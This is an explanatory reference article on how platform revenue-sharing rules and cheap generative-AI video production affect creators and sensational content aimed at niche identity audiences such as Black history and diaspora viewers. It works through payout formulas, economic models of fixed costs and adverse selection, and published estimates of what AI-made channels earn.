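# Generative AI and the Economics of Sensational Content for Niche Audiences

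## How do platforms pay for attention, and what is a niche audience?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, speech or video from a written instruction. With it, one person can make a narrated video in minutes. The largest social media platforms pay many of their users a share of advertising and subscription income, mostly according to how many people watch. Fast production and payment for views together give people a reason to make lurid videos in bulk. This reference covers the economics of making such videos for small audiences with a shared identity, such as viewers of Black history or emigrants who follow the news from home.

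These payments are generally called revenue sharing, and the people who receive them are called creators. YouTube, which Google owns, has run its revenue-sharing scheme, the YouTube Partner Program, for almost twenty years. YouTube (2026) reported in August 2026 that the program had more than 3 million creators.

### From one advertisement to one payment

Advertisers on YouTube pay for impressions, each of which is one showing of one advertisement. The price of a thousand impressions is the CPM, or cost per mille. *Understand ad revenue analytics*, a YouTube help page for creators, gives the example of a video with 5,000 views. Of these, 3,500 have no advertisement, 1,000 have one, and 500 have two, which makes 2,000 impressions. The advertiser pays $7 in total, so the CPM is $3.50.

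YouTube then pays the creator 55% of the net advertising revenue on long videos, which would be $3.85 of the $7 if nothing else were deducted first. Spread over all 5,000 views, that is 77 cents per 1,000 views. The amount a creator receives per 1,000 views is called RPM, or revenue per mille. YouTube's RPM also includes viewers' tips, channel memberships and income from YouTube Premium, the subscription that removes advertisements. The same video thus has a CPM of $3.50 and an RPM of 77 cents, so anyone comparing earnings needs to know which figure a creator is quoting.

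Many views carry no advertisement because the viewer pays for Premium, has just seen an advertisement, or is not someone any advertiser wants to reach at that moment. Views by Premium members earn the creator a share of subscription income instead. Earnings also depend on where viewers live, because advertisers compete harder for viewers in some countries than in others. A diaspora channel about Lagos or Manila whose viewers live in London or Toronto therefore earns at British or Canadian rates.

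YouTube may run advertisements on anyone's videos, but it keeps all the money until the channel joins its partner programme. To join, a channel needs 1,000 subscribers and either 4,000 hours of public viewing in the past twelve months or 10 million views of Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos, in the past 90 days. It must then pass a review. Both viewing requirements double for new applicants on 1 February 2027. According to *YouTube Partner Program requirements 2026*, a guide from AIR Media-Tech, a company that serves creators, a channel can take tips and sell memberships from 500 subscribers and receives 70% of that income.

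A channel with a narrow subject and a small audience will normally qualify through long videos. If the average viewer stays for eight minutes, 30,000 views in a year add up to 4,000 hours of watch time. The Shorts route takes about 111,000 views a day for three months.

### Payment from a pool

Advertisements on YouTube Shorts run between videos in the feed, so none belongs to a particular video. YouTube therefore pools the feed's advertising revenue each month and sets part of it aside for music licences. It sets aside half of the revenue associated with a Short that uses one track, two thirds if the Short uses two tracks, and nothing if it has no music. The rest forms the Creator Pool, which YouTube allocates to creators in the programme in proportion to their share of eligible views in each country. Creators keep 45% of their allocation.

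YouTube's example for Shorts assumes 100 million views in a country and £100,000 of advertising revenue. A fifth of the Shorts use one music track, so £10,000 pays for music and £90,000 goes into the creator pool. A creator with 1 million views is allocated 1% of the pool, £900, and keeps £405 of it. That is about 40 pence per thousand views (the RPM), but YouTube chose round numbers and real rates may be quite different.

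In this pooled payout, the platform divides one sum among creators by their share of total views, so each creator's pay depends on what everyone else uploads. Suppose other channels in the programme add another 100 million views in that country while advertisers spend no more. The same million views now make up half a percent of the total, and the creator's payment drops to £202.50. If the extra viewing brings in more advertising, the pool also grows and the payment need not fall. A flood of cheap Shorts therefore cuts the rate only to the extent that advertisers' spending grows more slowly than viewing, which outsiders can't easily observe.

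Pooling also affects part of what makers of long videos earn. Under terms YouTube set out in August 2026, 30% of net Premium revenue goes into pools, which YouTube divides by members' watch time and views before applying creators' usual share of 55% or 45%. If a member watches only long videos, creators receive 16.5 cents of each net subscription dollar.

### TikTok, Facebook and X

The other large platforms publish less about how they calculate pay. TikTok's *Introducing the New Creator Rewards Program* (2024) lists four factors in its pay formula for videos longer than a minute: originality, play duration (how long people watch and how many finish), engagement (likes, comments and shares) and search value, which rises when a video's subject matches popular search terms. TikTok adds a reward for the advertising that an account's followers watch. It gives no weights or percentage. The 2024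 eligibility requirements still applied in 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *TikTok Creators' Rewards Programme Faces Drastic Pay Reductions*.

Creators respond to such rules. While the scheme was being tested under an earlier name, the gaming creator John Hopper told Fortune (2023) that many people had joined and were prioritizing videos over a minute long, the minimum length for payment.

Facebook pays for almost every kind of post, including photographs and plain text. Payments depend on what Facebook (2026) calls qualified views, which exclude repeat views and views of less than five seconds. Longer watching can raise the payment, the viewer's region can raise or lower it, and reactions, comments and shares can increase a post's distribution. Facebook paid creators nearly $3 billion in 2025, 60% of it for Reels, its short videos.

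The entry requirements for the Facebook scheme are harder to establish. In spring 2026 Facebook was still sending invitations and planning open enrolment, and *How to Make Money on Facebook in 2026*, a guide from the social media tools company Buffer, found no published criteria. In June, *Facebook lowers monetization threshold for new creators* (Shah, 2026) reported that entry had become easier. Creators with 20,000 followers on Instagram, YouTube or TikTok and 30,000 recent video views can apply to a separate scheme, Creator Fast Track. *Facebook expands Creator Fast Track program to Brazil* (Hutchinson, 2026) noted that Brazilians get significantly less from it than North Americans.

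X, formerly Twitter, replaced its revenue-sharing scheme with the *Original Content Rewards Program* in September 2026. Creators now earn money when a paying X subscriber has at least half of a post on screen in the main feed. X does not state a rate per view in its description of the program.

| Programme | Entry terms, December 2026 | What the payment follows | Creator's published share | Source |
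|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, long videos | 1,000 subscribers, plus 4,000 watch hours in 12 months or 10 million Shorts views in 90 days | Advertisements on the creator's own videos | 55% of net revenue | YouTube |
| YouTube Shorts | Same as for long videos | Share of eligible views in each country's pool | 45% of the allocation | YouTube |
| TikTok Creator Rewards | Age 18, 10,000 followers, 100,000 views in 30 days | Four metrics, on videos of over a minute | None | TikTok |
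| Facebook Content Monetization | Invitation in spring 2026; later report of easier entry | Qualified views, watch time, region | None | Facebook |
| X Original Content Rewards | Age 18, paid subscription, 500 verified followers, 500,000 feed impressions from verified users in 90 days | Views by paying subscribers | None | X |

### What the formulas leave out

A computer can log everything in the third column without understanding the post. A viewer who clicks on a false story and stays for twenty minutes counts as much as one who does the same with a true story. On YouTube, long viewing earns money in a second way, because a longer video has room for advertisements in the middle.

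When platforms consider accuracy at all, they use it as a reason to withhold money. X excludes from payment misleading posts and any post that carries a helpful Community Note, a correction by other users. YouTube removes videos that break its general rules, but the reviewers who decide whether a channel may earn look for originality and variety. YouTube's channel policies in June 2026 listed "sensational or misleading" as a fault only in videos for children. In *Truth, a casualty in Meta’s content monetization program*, written for the Philippine fact-checking organisation VERA Files, Docot (2026) objects that corrections on Facebook arrive after the creator has earned the money.

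Sensational content is material whose appeal rests on shock, secrecy, revenge, sex or scandal. These features suit the payment formulas well. A shocking title gets people to click, and viewers stay to the end to learn a promised secret or see the punishment in a revenge plot. A sensational story can still be true. For decades, Oklahoma schools taught little about the 1921 Tulsa massacre, in which a white mob destroyed a Black district, so a video promising the history that your teachers left out may well be accurate.

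The limits advertisers set concern what a video depicts. Under YouTube's *Advertiser-friendly content guidelines*, videos showing romance, kissing and dramatised violence without gore can all earn full advertising revenue. Videos showing dead bodies with obvious injuries earn only limited revenue, even on a history channel. A careful documentary that shows photographs of a lynching victim can therefore earn less per view than an invented tale of plantation revenge with bloodless pictures. The invented tale might still break YouTube's separate rule against mass-produced videos, but not because it is invented.

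### Small audiences with a shared identity

A niche audience is a small audience with a shared interest that mass-market media serve poorly. Small is a relative term. There are tens of millions of Black Americans, but far fewer of them will watch a forty-minute program about a Black senator of the 1870s, and television rarely airs one. Other niches form around hobbies such as model trains or fly fishing, but the niches most relevant to this report form around identity.

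An identity-based information ecosystem is the set of media, creators and sharing habits through which people of one ethnic, national, religious or other identity learn about themselves and the world. For Black history in the United States, it includes YouTube channels, podcasts, Black-owned newspapers, churches and the stories grandparents tell. For a diaspora, it might be a few news channels in the home language, some Facebook pages and a family group chat where relatives share videos about the election back home.

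Trust probably matters more in niche media than in general media. When a false story about a US president spreads, dozens of newsrooms can check it the same day. A false story about an enslaved woman in 1850s Georgia, or a state governor in Nigeria, may interest only a handful of people with the means to check it, and most viewers will never hear from them. Viewers instead rely on whether the teller seems to be one of their own, which they judge largely by shared references such as the right names and places, a familiar grievance, or a hymn in the background. A language model can supply on request the references that a member of the community learns over a lifetime. Many viewers also have good reason to prefer a source from inside the community, because mainstream outlets have a history of neglecting and distorting its stories.

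One weakness in this argument is that close communities also know things outsiders don't. A viewer from the town in question may spot a wrong street name at once. This knowledge protects recent and local news better than nineteenth-century history, which nobody alive remembers.

### The steps that AI has made cheap

A short documentary used to take a writer, a narrator, someone to find or draw the pictures, and an editor. Software now does each of these jobs from a brief prompt. A language model drafts the script and a synthetic voice reads it. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) describes tools such as Kling AI and Google's Veo 3 that turn a still image or a sentence into video. Google has built Veo 3 into YouTube Shorts. The advertising trade publication PPC Land reported in 2025 that some creators took successful videos from Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok,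 added AI dubbing and subtitles, and posted them on Western platforms. Some operations ran several accounts and produced dozens of videos a day.

A content farm is an operation that produces large amounts of cheap material mainly to earn money from attention. Content farms are older than generative AI, and their early products were mostly articles. AI slop is the common name for low-effort AI-generated material that farms or individuals make in bulk to draw views. What counts as slop depends partly on the viewer. Li and Banks analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments that used the term and defined slop as "audience-contested" AI content, with visible defects, that platforms help to spread. Everyone in their sample had already chosen to use this insulting term, so the study is a better guide to what annoys viewers than to what most viewers think.

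Li and Banks also report the defence that slop meets a demand for very specific material that people cannot or will not make in sufficient quantity. Critics answer that this ignores the harm to society and to creative communities. The defence has some force where mass-market media have left a gap, as in Black history and diaspora news. But a viewer who looks for a film about her great-grandmother's town wants to learn about the town, and a script that a language model made up will not teach her anything about it.

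## What does economic theory predict when a video costs almost nothing to make?

Cheap production ought to help the smallest audiences most, because almost the whole cost of a video is fixed, meaning that it stays the same whatever the size of the audience. A forty-minute programme about a Black senator of the 1870s costs as much to make for fifty thousand viewers as for five million, and fifty thousand may not attract enough advertising to pay for it. A broadcaster can therefore turn it down without any prejudice. The benefit of cheaper production to small audiences depends largely on whether viewers can find the good videos among the cheap ones, and on how the platform pays for them.

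### Fixed costs and small groups

The economist Joel Waldfogel worked this argument out for American radio. Waldfogel (1999), in *Preference Externalities*, starts with someone in Fargo, North Dakota, who wants Afghan food. A restaurant has to pay for its kitchen however few people eat there, so she will get her dinner only if enough other people in Fargo want the same thing. Waldfogel calls the benefit that people with similar tastes bring each other a preference externality. (An externality is a side effect on other people that no price reflects.)

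Customers with different tastes may not help each other, and may even harm each other. In Waldfogel's example, a fruit seller needs ten customers to stay in business. Five people in a town eat only apples, and five prefer bananas but will settle for apples, so the town has an apple seller. Then five people who eat only bananas move in. A banana seller can now attract ten customers, so the apple seller closes and the five people who eat only apples have no fruit to buy. If a seller needed only one customer, the town would have both fruits.

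Waldfogel tested the idea on 1997 listening figures from 246 radio markets. Formats with mostly Black audiences drew 61% of Black listeners and about 3% of white ones. For each additional million Black residents, a market had about seven more stations in these formats, and the share of Black residents listening in an average quarter-hour was about 3 percentage points higher. Additional white residents made no measurable difference to Black listening. They seemed to reduce the number of Black-targeted stations slightly, but Waldfogel's later journal article (2003) describes the effects between groups more cautiously, as much smaller and inconsistent in direction.

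Waldfogel's 2007 book *The Tyranny of the Market* reports a starker result for newspapers: Black residents were less likely to subscribe in cities with larger white populations. A typical American city has several radio stations but only one major daily paper, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of his business school, so the editors have to choose which readers to aim it at.

Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2016), in *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities*, calculated that a planner would have to value a white listener two to three times as much as a Black one to choose the radio stations that American cities actually had.

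One problem is that advertisers, not listeners, pay for radio, so a show that a few people love earns no more than one that the same number leave on in the background. Siegelman and Waldfogel (2001) point out in *Race and radio* that a format for a small audience can be missing even when it would be worth more to its listeners than it costs, because advertising alone won't cover the cost. YouTube's payments per thousand views work the same way.

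Waldfogel saw two ways to serve small audiences better, a bigger market or a lower fixed cost. In 1999 he expected satellite and internet radio to help, because they could combine a listener in Fargo who wanted rock in Spanish with like-minded people across the country. The economist Tyler Cowen, reviewing the book for the blog Marginal Revolution (2007), praised its account of fixed costs but was less pessimistic and wanted more emphasis on satellite radio. YouTube now provides the bigger market, and generative AI lowers the fixed cost. By this theory, viewers of Black history and diaspora news should be better served than ever.

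An extra radio station raised the share of people listening by at most about a tenth of a percentage point, from an average of about 16%, so most of its listeners came from other stations. New stations for Black listeners were better at reaching people who would otherwise have had the radio off, as one would expect where listeners had few stations to choose from.

### A niche worth $3,000 a month

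A hypothetical example shows how free entry affects a small market. A niche draws 1,000,000 views a month and the platform pays creators $3 per 1,000 views, so the niche earns creators $3,000 a month in total. If a video costs $2,000 to make, the niche can support only one, and its creator makes a $1,000 profit. If a second creator entered and they split the audience evenly, each would take in $1,500 and lose $500.

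Now software lowers the cost of a video to $5. Makers keep adding videos as long as each new one earns more than that, until about 600 videos share the $3,000. In general, the number of videos is V × r / c, where V is the niche's monthly views, r is the payment per view and c is the cost of a video. Each video gets c / r views, here about 1,667, and earns just enough to cover its cost.

If an educator still spends $2,000 on a video and now shares the niche with hundreds of $5 videos, the educator's income depends on how viewers respond.

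| What viewers do (illustrative) | Views in the niche | Videos | Educator's views | Educator's income | After the $2,000 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the educator's video exists | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | $3,000 | +$1,000 |
| Spread evenly over all videos | 1,000,000 | 600 | 1,667 | $5 | −$1,995 |
| 400,000 views stay loyal, the rest spread evenly | 1,000,000 | 360 | 401,667 | $1,205 | −$795 |
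| 700,000 views stay loyal, the rest spread evenly | 1,000,000 | 180 | 701,667 | $2,105 | +$105 |
| 400,000 stay loyal and AI videos double total viewing | 2,000,000 | 960 | 401,667 | $1,205 | −$795 |

If views spread evenly across videos, the educator loses money long before there are 600 videos. One $5 rival is enough, because half the niche brings in only $1,500. To break even on advertising alone, the educator needs about 665,000 loyal views a month, two thirds of the old niche. YouTube creators also receive 70% of membership fees, so an educator with 400,000 loyal views a month could cover the loss with 228 members paying $5 a month.

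When cheap videos bring new people to the subject, the educator does not gain automatically. Under free entry, the revenue from the extra million views pays for another 600 cheap videos, and the educator earns the same $1,205 as before. The educator gains only by permanently winning over some of the newcomers. In this case, about 265,000 of the extra million views would be enough.

Real viewing is much more lopsided than this. *After One-Click Video* (Zou and Xu, 2026) cites a 2018 study of YouTube in which the top 3% of channels took more than 85% of views. With viewing this lopsided, a few of the 600 videos take most of the money. People still enter, since someone who risks $5 a time can afford to lose nearly every time.

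The same arithmetic shows where cheap production does good. A niche with 200,000 views a month is worth $600, so nobody serves it when a video costs $2,000, but it can support up to 120 videos at $5 each. Educators can use the software too, and one whose cost falls to $500 a video breaks even at about 167,000 views a month.

How far that cost can fall depends on how much of it comes from checking the content. Zou and Xu report that Zou's video team used to need five days to make a five-minute science video with animated graphics. In autumn 2026, the team began using a language model to write a program that draws the frames. It can now make three to five videos a day if Zou checks each one, or twenty if nobody checks anything but how they look. These figures imply that checking takes at least three quarters of the time spent on a careful video. This is one team's estimate, but it suggests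 that checking makes up most of the remaining fixed cost. Educators who check their sources still have to spend that time and compete with people who skip the checking.

### More draws, lower average

Cheap entry can also give people better books and videos because more are released. Nobody knows beforehand which ones the public will like, so each release is another chance at a hit. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) explain in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* that if the number of new books doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 and average quality stays the same, the hundredth-best book is better than before. If the number stays the same and average quality falls, readers lose. If the number rises while average quality falls, the hundredth-best book may be better or worse, depending on which change is larger.

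Monthly e-book releases on Amazon roughly tripled between 2022 and late 2025, while average use fell. Reimers and Waldfogel have since lowered their estimates of how much readers gained. In January 2026 they calculated that AI could eventually raise consumer surplus, the value readers get beyond what they pay, by a quarter to a half. In May, NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026) estimated that the actual rise in releases had raised it by about 5%, whereas the same number of books at the new lower average would have reduced it by 13%. The latest version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), estimates only a modest gain from AI books. The release counts are data, but the estimated gains come from a model of how readers choose, and the changes between versions show how much they depend on it.

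These estimates also measure a book's quality by how many people use it. That is fair for a romance novel, but a made-up biography of an enslaved woman could also score well. A larger number of popular videos is therefore weak evidence that viewers in a history niche are better informed.

Niche audiences benefit from low-cost production only if producers can make the videos those audiences lack. Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, models a platform where AI content costs nothing to make but does not match the distribution of viewers' tastes, so some segments get too much content and some niches too little. The model assumes this mismatch, but a content farm operator can request a video on any subject. The operator may have less control over the details that matter to people who know the subject well.

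### Fewer views, and less money for each view

In the niche above, the educator lost money only because rivals took views, while the rate stayed at $3. With a pooled payout, like the one for YouTube Shorts, the rate can also fall, so a creator can lose money without losing any viewers.

An educator with 400,000 loyal views earns $1,200 from a $3,000 pool shared across 1,000,000 views. If other people's uploads double the total views and the pool doesn't grow, the payment halves to $600. If half of the educator's views then move to other videos in the pool, it drops to $300. Loyalty protects a creator from losing views, but it doesn't stop the payment per view from falling. Videos on unrelated subjects also lower that rate. A flood of AI cat videos in a country's Shorts feed can reduce what a Black history channel earns from its Shorts, unless advertising grows as fast as viewing.

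Before cheap AI video existed, TikTok's Creator Fund was a clear example of a pool of money for creators that did not grow. The fund opened in 2020 and paid American creators $200 million a year. Tubefilter's *Hank Green Has A Problem With TikTok's Creator Fund* (2022) reported that Hank Green, a science educator with 6.3 million TikTok followers, earned about 5 cents per 1,000 views in 2020 and about 2.5 cents by January 2022, although his audience had grown.

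Green also estimated what a view was worth to TikTok. He had paid TikTok $3 to $6 per 1,000 showings of his own ads, and his followers told him they saw about one ad for every ten videos. TikTok was therefore taking in 30 to 60 cents per 1,000 video views, and a YouTube-style share would have given creators at least 16 cents. Platformer's *How creator funds fall short for creators* also contrasted a capped fund with YouTube's uncapped percentage.

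These figures come from one creator, and TikTok did not publish its formula, so nobody outside the company can prove that dilution caused the whole fall. Dilution is still the most likely explanation, because the fund was a fixed sum and the number of creators sharing it was growing. These creators were making videos by hand. TikTok closed the fund in December 2023.

There is some evidence that AI is diluting the market for books. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran AI detection on the full text of 14,419 self-published fiction e-books and matched them to daily sales. They found that the sales lead of books with no AI text over books with a lot of it was 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres where more titles were on Kindle Unlimited, a subscription service where books compete for a shared pool of borrowers. That fits the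 theory, but the study can't separate the effect of Kindle Unlimited from other differences between genres. The headline growth figures, 19.2 times as many selling titles and 8.9 times the revenue, are hard to interpret because the sample includes only books released since January 2023, so the number on sale was bound to rise sharply from a low start. Comparing each book's sales up to 90 days after release avoids this problem. On that measure, revenue per book fell for books without AI text in seven of eight genres between the 2023 and 2025 releases.

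### When viewers cannot judge accuracy

Loyalty protects the educator in the example only if viewers can recognise what they are loyal to. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the market for used cars to show what can go wrong when buyers can't judge quality. Suppose half the cars for sale are good, worth $10,000 to a buyer and $8,000 to the owner. The other half are bad cars, or "lemons" in American slang, worth $4,000 to a buyer and less to the owner. Only the owner knows which is which, so a buyer will offer at most the average, $7,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, and once buyers realise that only lemons are left, the price falls to $4,000. No good cars are sold, even though buyers would pay more for them than their owners want. Economists call this adverse selection.

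Online videos are free to watch, so a viewer's click partly takes the place of a price. A viewer who can't tell a careful film about Tulsa from an invented one is equally likely to click on either, and the platform pays the same for both. The careful film costs more to make, so its maker leaves the market first. If viewers come to think that many films on the subject are rubbish, they click less on all of them, including the remaining careful ones.

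The analogy with cars understates one problem with video. A car buyer discovers a bad gearbox within weeks. Zou and Xu describe content as an experience good, which people can judge only after using it, and that is true of whether a video is enjoyable. But a viewer can watch an invented story to the end, love it, and never learn that the letters in it were fake. This weakens the usual remedies. Wikisum, an online collection of summaries of academic works, lists guarantees, brand names and certification among the market's answers to Akerlof's problem. A brand name keeps a seller honest because disappointed customers stay away. Viewers who never find out that a channel misled them keep coming back, so the channel still builds a good reputation.

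Certification by people who can check the work should do better. A historian who invents a source risks her standing among other historians, even if no viewer notices. But many good educators in small communities have no such credentials, and a faceless channel can claim credentials it does not have.

Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, builds Akerlof's logic into a model of generative AI. Some makers draw on years of learning, and others rely mainly on generated output. A buyer, such as a journal editor or a platform, can pay to inspect each item. Inspection is worthwhile when g × Δq is at least k, where g is how reliably inspection tells the two kinds of work apart (from 0 to 1), Δq is the difference in their value to the buyer, and k is the cost of inspecting one item. Otherwise, all makers receive the same reward, equal to the average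 value of everything on offer.

In an illustrative example, a careful video is worth $10 to the buyer and costs $6 to make, while a generated one is worth $2 and costs next to nothing. Inspection costs $3. If g is 0.5, inspecting is worth 0.5 × $8 = $4 per video, so the buyer inspects. As AI improves, the two kinds of video look more alike and g drops to 0.25. Inspecting is now worth only $2, so the buyer stops and pays everyone the average value. If 80% of the videos are careful ones, the average is $8.40, which covers their makers' costs. If only 40% are, the average is $5.20, which does not, so those makers leave and the average falls to $2. Cao concludes that better AI makes the problem worse, because polished output is harder to tell from careful work.

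Careful makers leave in this model largely because Cao assumes that generated work is worth less to the buyer than careful work costs to produce. If a generated video were worth $7 in the example, the average could not fall below $6 and the careful makers would stay. Cao does not estimate any of these quantities, and acknowledges that reputation, subsidies or love of the work may keep some careful makers going.

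The paper's empirical evidence is a set of cases in four stages, from medicine, where doctors still check AI drafts, to content platforms, which reward attention whatever its source. In one case, an examination of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, found at least 50 with fabricated citations that the reviewers had missed. For platforms, Cao's evidence is mainly that YouTube neither limits the reach of videos labelled as AI-made nor bars them from earning money. These cases show that checking is weak or absent, but none of them measures whether careful video makers give up.

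Platforms also fit the model less well than journals do. A journal editor wants sound papers and may fail to spot the bad ones. A platform that sells advertising earns about as much from false stories as from true ones, so Δq in Cao's model is close to zero for the platform, and inspection isn't worthwhile even if it is cheap and perfect. Better AI detectors would change little unless false stories began to drive away viewers or advertisers, or a rule forced the platform to act on them. The appendix to Cao's paper allows for this by distinguishing the buyer's private benefit from the benefit to society, which may be much larger.

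Cao also answers the objection that careful work could survive as a premium product, as handwoven cloth did after the power loom. Cao replies that today's research is used to produce tomorrow's, whereas cloth is not used to design looms. This is partly persuasive for Black history videos, because their scripts may draw on whatever is already online, including invented stories. But an individual educator can do well with a small paying audience, as the example of the 228 members suggests.

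### Trying videos out on viewers

Even if viewers can't judge a video before they click, the platform can watch how they react. Zou and Xu describe how this works on the large feeds. The platform shows a new video to perhaps a hundred people. If they respond better than viewers of similar videos, it shows the video to about five hundred, and then to progressively larger groups. The platform doesn't need a large staff of editors, but each test view takes a few seconds of somebody's attention, and the total supply of attention is fixed.

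If the number of new videos rises tenfold, the platform can give each one a tenth as many trial viewers, but then luck plays a much larger part in determining which videos advance. Or it can keep a hundred trial viewers per video, but then untested videos take up ten times as much of people's viewing, so a share that was 10% would become 100%.

Dilution makes the trials less useful even if they stay as accurate as before. Suppose 90% of good videos pass and 10% of mediocre ones do. If 5% of uploads are good, about 30% of the videos that pass are good. If mass production reduces the good share to 0.05% of uploads, fewer than 0.5% of the videos that pass are good, because so many more mediocre videos pass by chance.

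Zou and Xu combine these pieces in a simulation with three rounds of trials, of 100, 500 and 2,500 viewers per video. Good videos make up 5% of uploads at the start, and their number stays the same while uploads grow. Until uploads have tripled, almost everything in the top round is good. At ten times the original number of uploads, about 12% of the top round is good, and at a hundred times, about 0.1%. Even if good videos multiply as fast as the rest, they make up only about 10% of the top round at a hundred times the original uploads. When the extra videos are designed to only just pass the trials, good videos make up only about 7% of the top round once uploads have tripled.

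Zou and Xu's simulation uses no platform data. They chose illustrative values for every setting and based their account of how trials work on Zou's experience in the trade. When they halved or doubled one setting at a time, good videos lost their majority in the top round once uploads reached between about three and forty times their original number. With three settings changed in the platform's favour at once, that point moved to between fifty and nearly two hundred times. The direction of the result is therefore robust within the model, but the tipping point is very uncertain. Real platforms also have information that the simulation leaves out, such as who subscribes to a channel and what people search for. Viewers who search for a subject by name depend less on the feed.

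A small niche may run short of trial viewers sooner because it has fewer people. In the example of the 600 videos, showing each one to 100 trial viewers would take 60,000 of the niche's 1,000,000 monthly views, or 6%. If the cost of a video fell from $5 to 50 cents, there would be room for 6,000 videos, and the first round of trials would take 60% of all viewing. Free entry would probably stop short of that, because viewers would give up on the feed long before then.

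The simulation also defines good videos narrowly, as the ones that more people watch to the end, so a gripping false story counts as good. The trials would promote such a story even when uploads were few and the selection worked as designed.

Zou and Xu expect platforms to respond to a flood of videos by protecting the accounts that already attract advertisers and making it harder for unknown ones to get in. If they are right, a historian with an established channel is somewhat safer, but one who starts now may never get her hundred trial viewers, even if she takes the same care and has better tools.

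## How much do AI-made channels earn?

People keep making cheap videos for a niche only while the videos earn back their cost, so the number of videos depends on the income a maker can expect. YouTube, TikTok and Facebook know what each AI-made channel earns but do not publish it. Zou and Xu note that the platforms have released no numbers on the "one-click" explainer videos that spread in autumn 2026.

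Some creators state their income, and a few let journalists look at their payment records. For the rest, analysts multiply a channel's public view count by assumed earnings per view. Most of the large sums in the press are estimates of this kind.

### The $117 million estimate

The best-known figures come from Kapwing, which makes AI-powered video tools, according to The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop*. A striking total brings such a company publicity, so its method deserves a close look. For its *AI Slop Report*, which uses data from October 2025, Kapwing went through the 100 top trending YouTube channels in every country and picked out by hand those it considered AI slop. It then took those channels' views, subscribers and estimated yearly revenue from Social Blade, a website that tracks YouTube statistics.

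According to the Daily Dot's *Make it stop*, Kapwing looked at 15,000 channels worldwide and classed 278 of them (1.9%) as AI slop. Together, these 278 had 63 billion views, 221 million subscribers and an estimated income of $117 million a year.

Kapwing also opened a new YouTube account and watched the first 500 Shorts in its feed. The first 16 contained no AI slop, but 104 of the 500, or 21%, were AI-generated. The Daily Dot's headline reported this as 20% of all YouTube videos. The sample came from one account on one occasion, and another new account might have received a different mix.

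The $117 million averages about $420,000 a channel, but a typical channel on the list probably earns much less because the largest channels raise the mean. Kapwing estimated that Bandar Apna Dost, an Indian channel about a realistic monkey in human situations, earns $4,251,500 a year, and that Three Minutes Wisdom, a South Korean channel in which cute pets defeat wild animals, earns $4,036,500. Both estimates are about ten times the mean. If twenty channels on the list averaged $3 million, the other 258 would average about $221,000. Every channel in the sample was already among its country's top 100, so the mean doesn't measure a newcomer's chance of getting there.

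The dollar figures are also much less certain than their precision suggests. Social Blade does not publish its formula, but according to Blackbox Operations' *Social Blade AdSense*, Social Blade typically assumes that 1,000 views earn between $0.25 and $4.00. Kapwing used the midpoint of Social Blade's estimates, which would be $2.125 per 1,000 views for that range.

Bandar Apna Dost's estimated earnings of $4,251,500 a year are almost certainly a view count multiplied by $2.125 per 1,000 views, a rate that nobody measured on this channel. At that rate, the estimate corresponds to 2.0 billion views a year. The channel had 2.07 billion views in total, and most of the leading AI channels had published their videos only in the previous few months. The same 2.0 billion views would earn $500,000 a year at the low end of the range of rates and $8 million at the high end.

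The owner's actual income could be lower still. Blackbox Operations describes the range as what advertisers pay before YouTube keeps its 45%. Kapwing's figure must also be before YouTube's share, because otherwise the channel would have needed 3.6 billion views in a year, far more than it had ever had. Subtracting that share leaves about $2.3 million.

Video format could matter even more. Shopify, the e-commerce company, puts creators' earnings from Shorts at 1 to 8 cents per 1,000 views. If the monkey clips are mostly Shorts, their 2 billion views earned between $20,000 and $160,000. At the same rates, the $117 million would fall to between $550,000 and $4.4 million if every view came from a Short. Some of the 278 channels surely make longer videos, so their total earnings are probably between that range and $117 million, but nobody outside YouTube can be more exact.

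A guide from the video editor CapCut, *How to Track Social Blade YouTube Income & Boost Your Earnings*, lists further sources of error, including viewers' location, the season and ad blockers. Social Blade also leaves out income from YouTube Premium, which would make its estimates too low. In *TubeCensus*, a count of YouTube channels, Eggleston, Handler and Pacheco (2026) classed Social Blade's data as neither transparent nor replicable.

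Kapwing said that such channels may be making millions if they earn money from their views at all. Some no longer can, because YouTube has removed 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views, Constantin (2026) reported in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*. Others tend to leave out Kapwing's caveat when they repeat its estimate. Fortune (2026) reported that the campaign group Fairplay had found that top AI slop channels aimed at children "have earned over $4.25 million in annual revenue", the same sum Kapwing estimated for the monkey channel alone.

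Kapwing has since published a similar estimate for music. Paste's *10 biggest AI music artists have made $6.1 million* reports that the company used streaming and follower figures from Spotify and YouTube, so the estimate has the same weakness.

### What creators say they earn

The best-documented income belongs to Adavia Davis, a 22-year-old American who runs five active channels. For its profile of him, *This 22-year-old college dropout with an AI powered YouTube empire* (Roytburg, 2025), Fortune reviewed screenshots of his analytics and recent payout records from AdSense, the Google service that pays YouTube creators. These indicated that he earns about $700,000 a year before costs. Davis put his revenue at $40,000 to $60,000 a month and his running costs at about $6,500, mostly for small salaried teams. That would leave him $33,500 to $53,500 a month before tax.

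His most lucrative channel, Boring History, makes six-hour history documentaries to fall asleep to. Software writes the script, draws the pictures and narrates in a British accent, and a video can cost as little as $60 to make. Davis said his videos average about 2 million views a day. On those figures, he earns about 96 cents per 1,000 views, less than half the rate used in Kapwing's estimates, even though some of his videos are long enough to carry many advertisements.

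Davis has reasons to look successful, since he sells an online course and his business partner built TubeGen, the software that makes the videos. But publicity also cost him money. Within days of his posting a promotional video showing how he made the sleep documentaries, scores of imitators entered the niche. Such imitation is expected in a market that anyone can enter, and Davis expects individual creators to have only until about 2027 to make meaningful profits from long AI videos.

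Mark Lawrence I Garilao, a computer science student in the Philippines, earned much less. He told the American broadcaster NPR that he had made $9,000 in May 2025, his best month (MPR News, *‘AI slop’ videos may be annoying, but they’re racking up views*, 2025). That is more than a year's salary in the kind of entry-level job he expects after graduating. He makes one or two clips a day about an animated kitten, and each takes an hour or two. May was unusually good because he had added characters from a popular meme.

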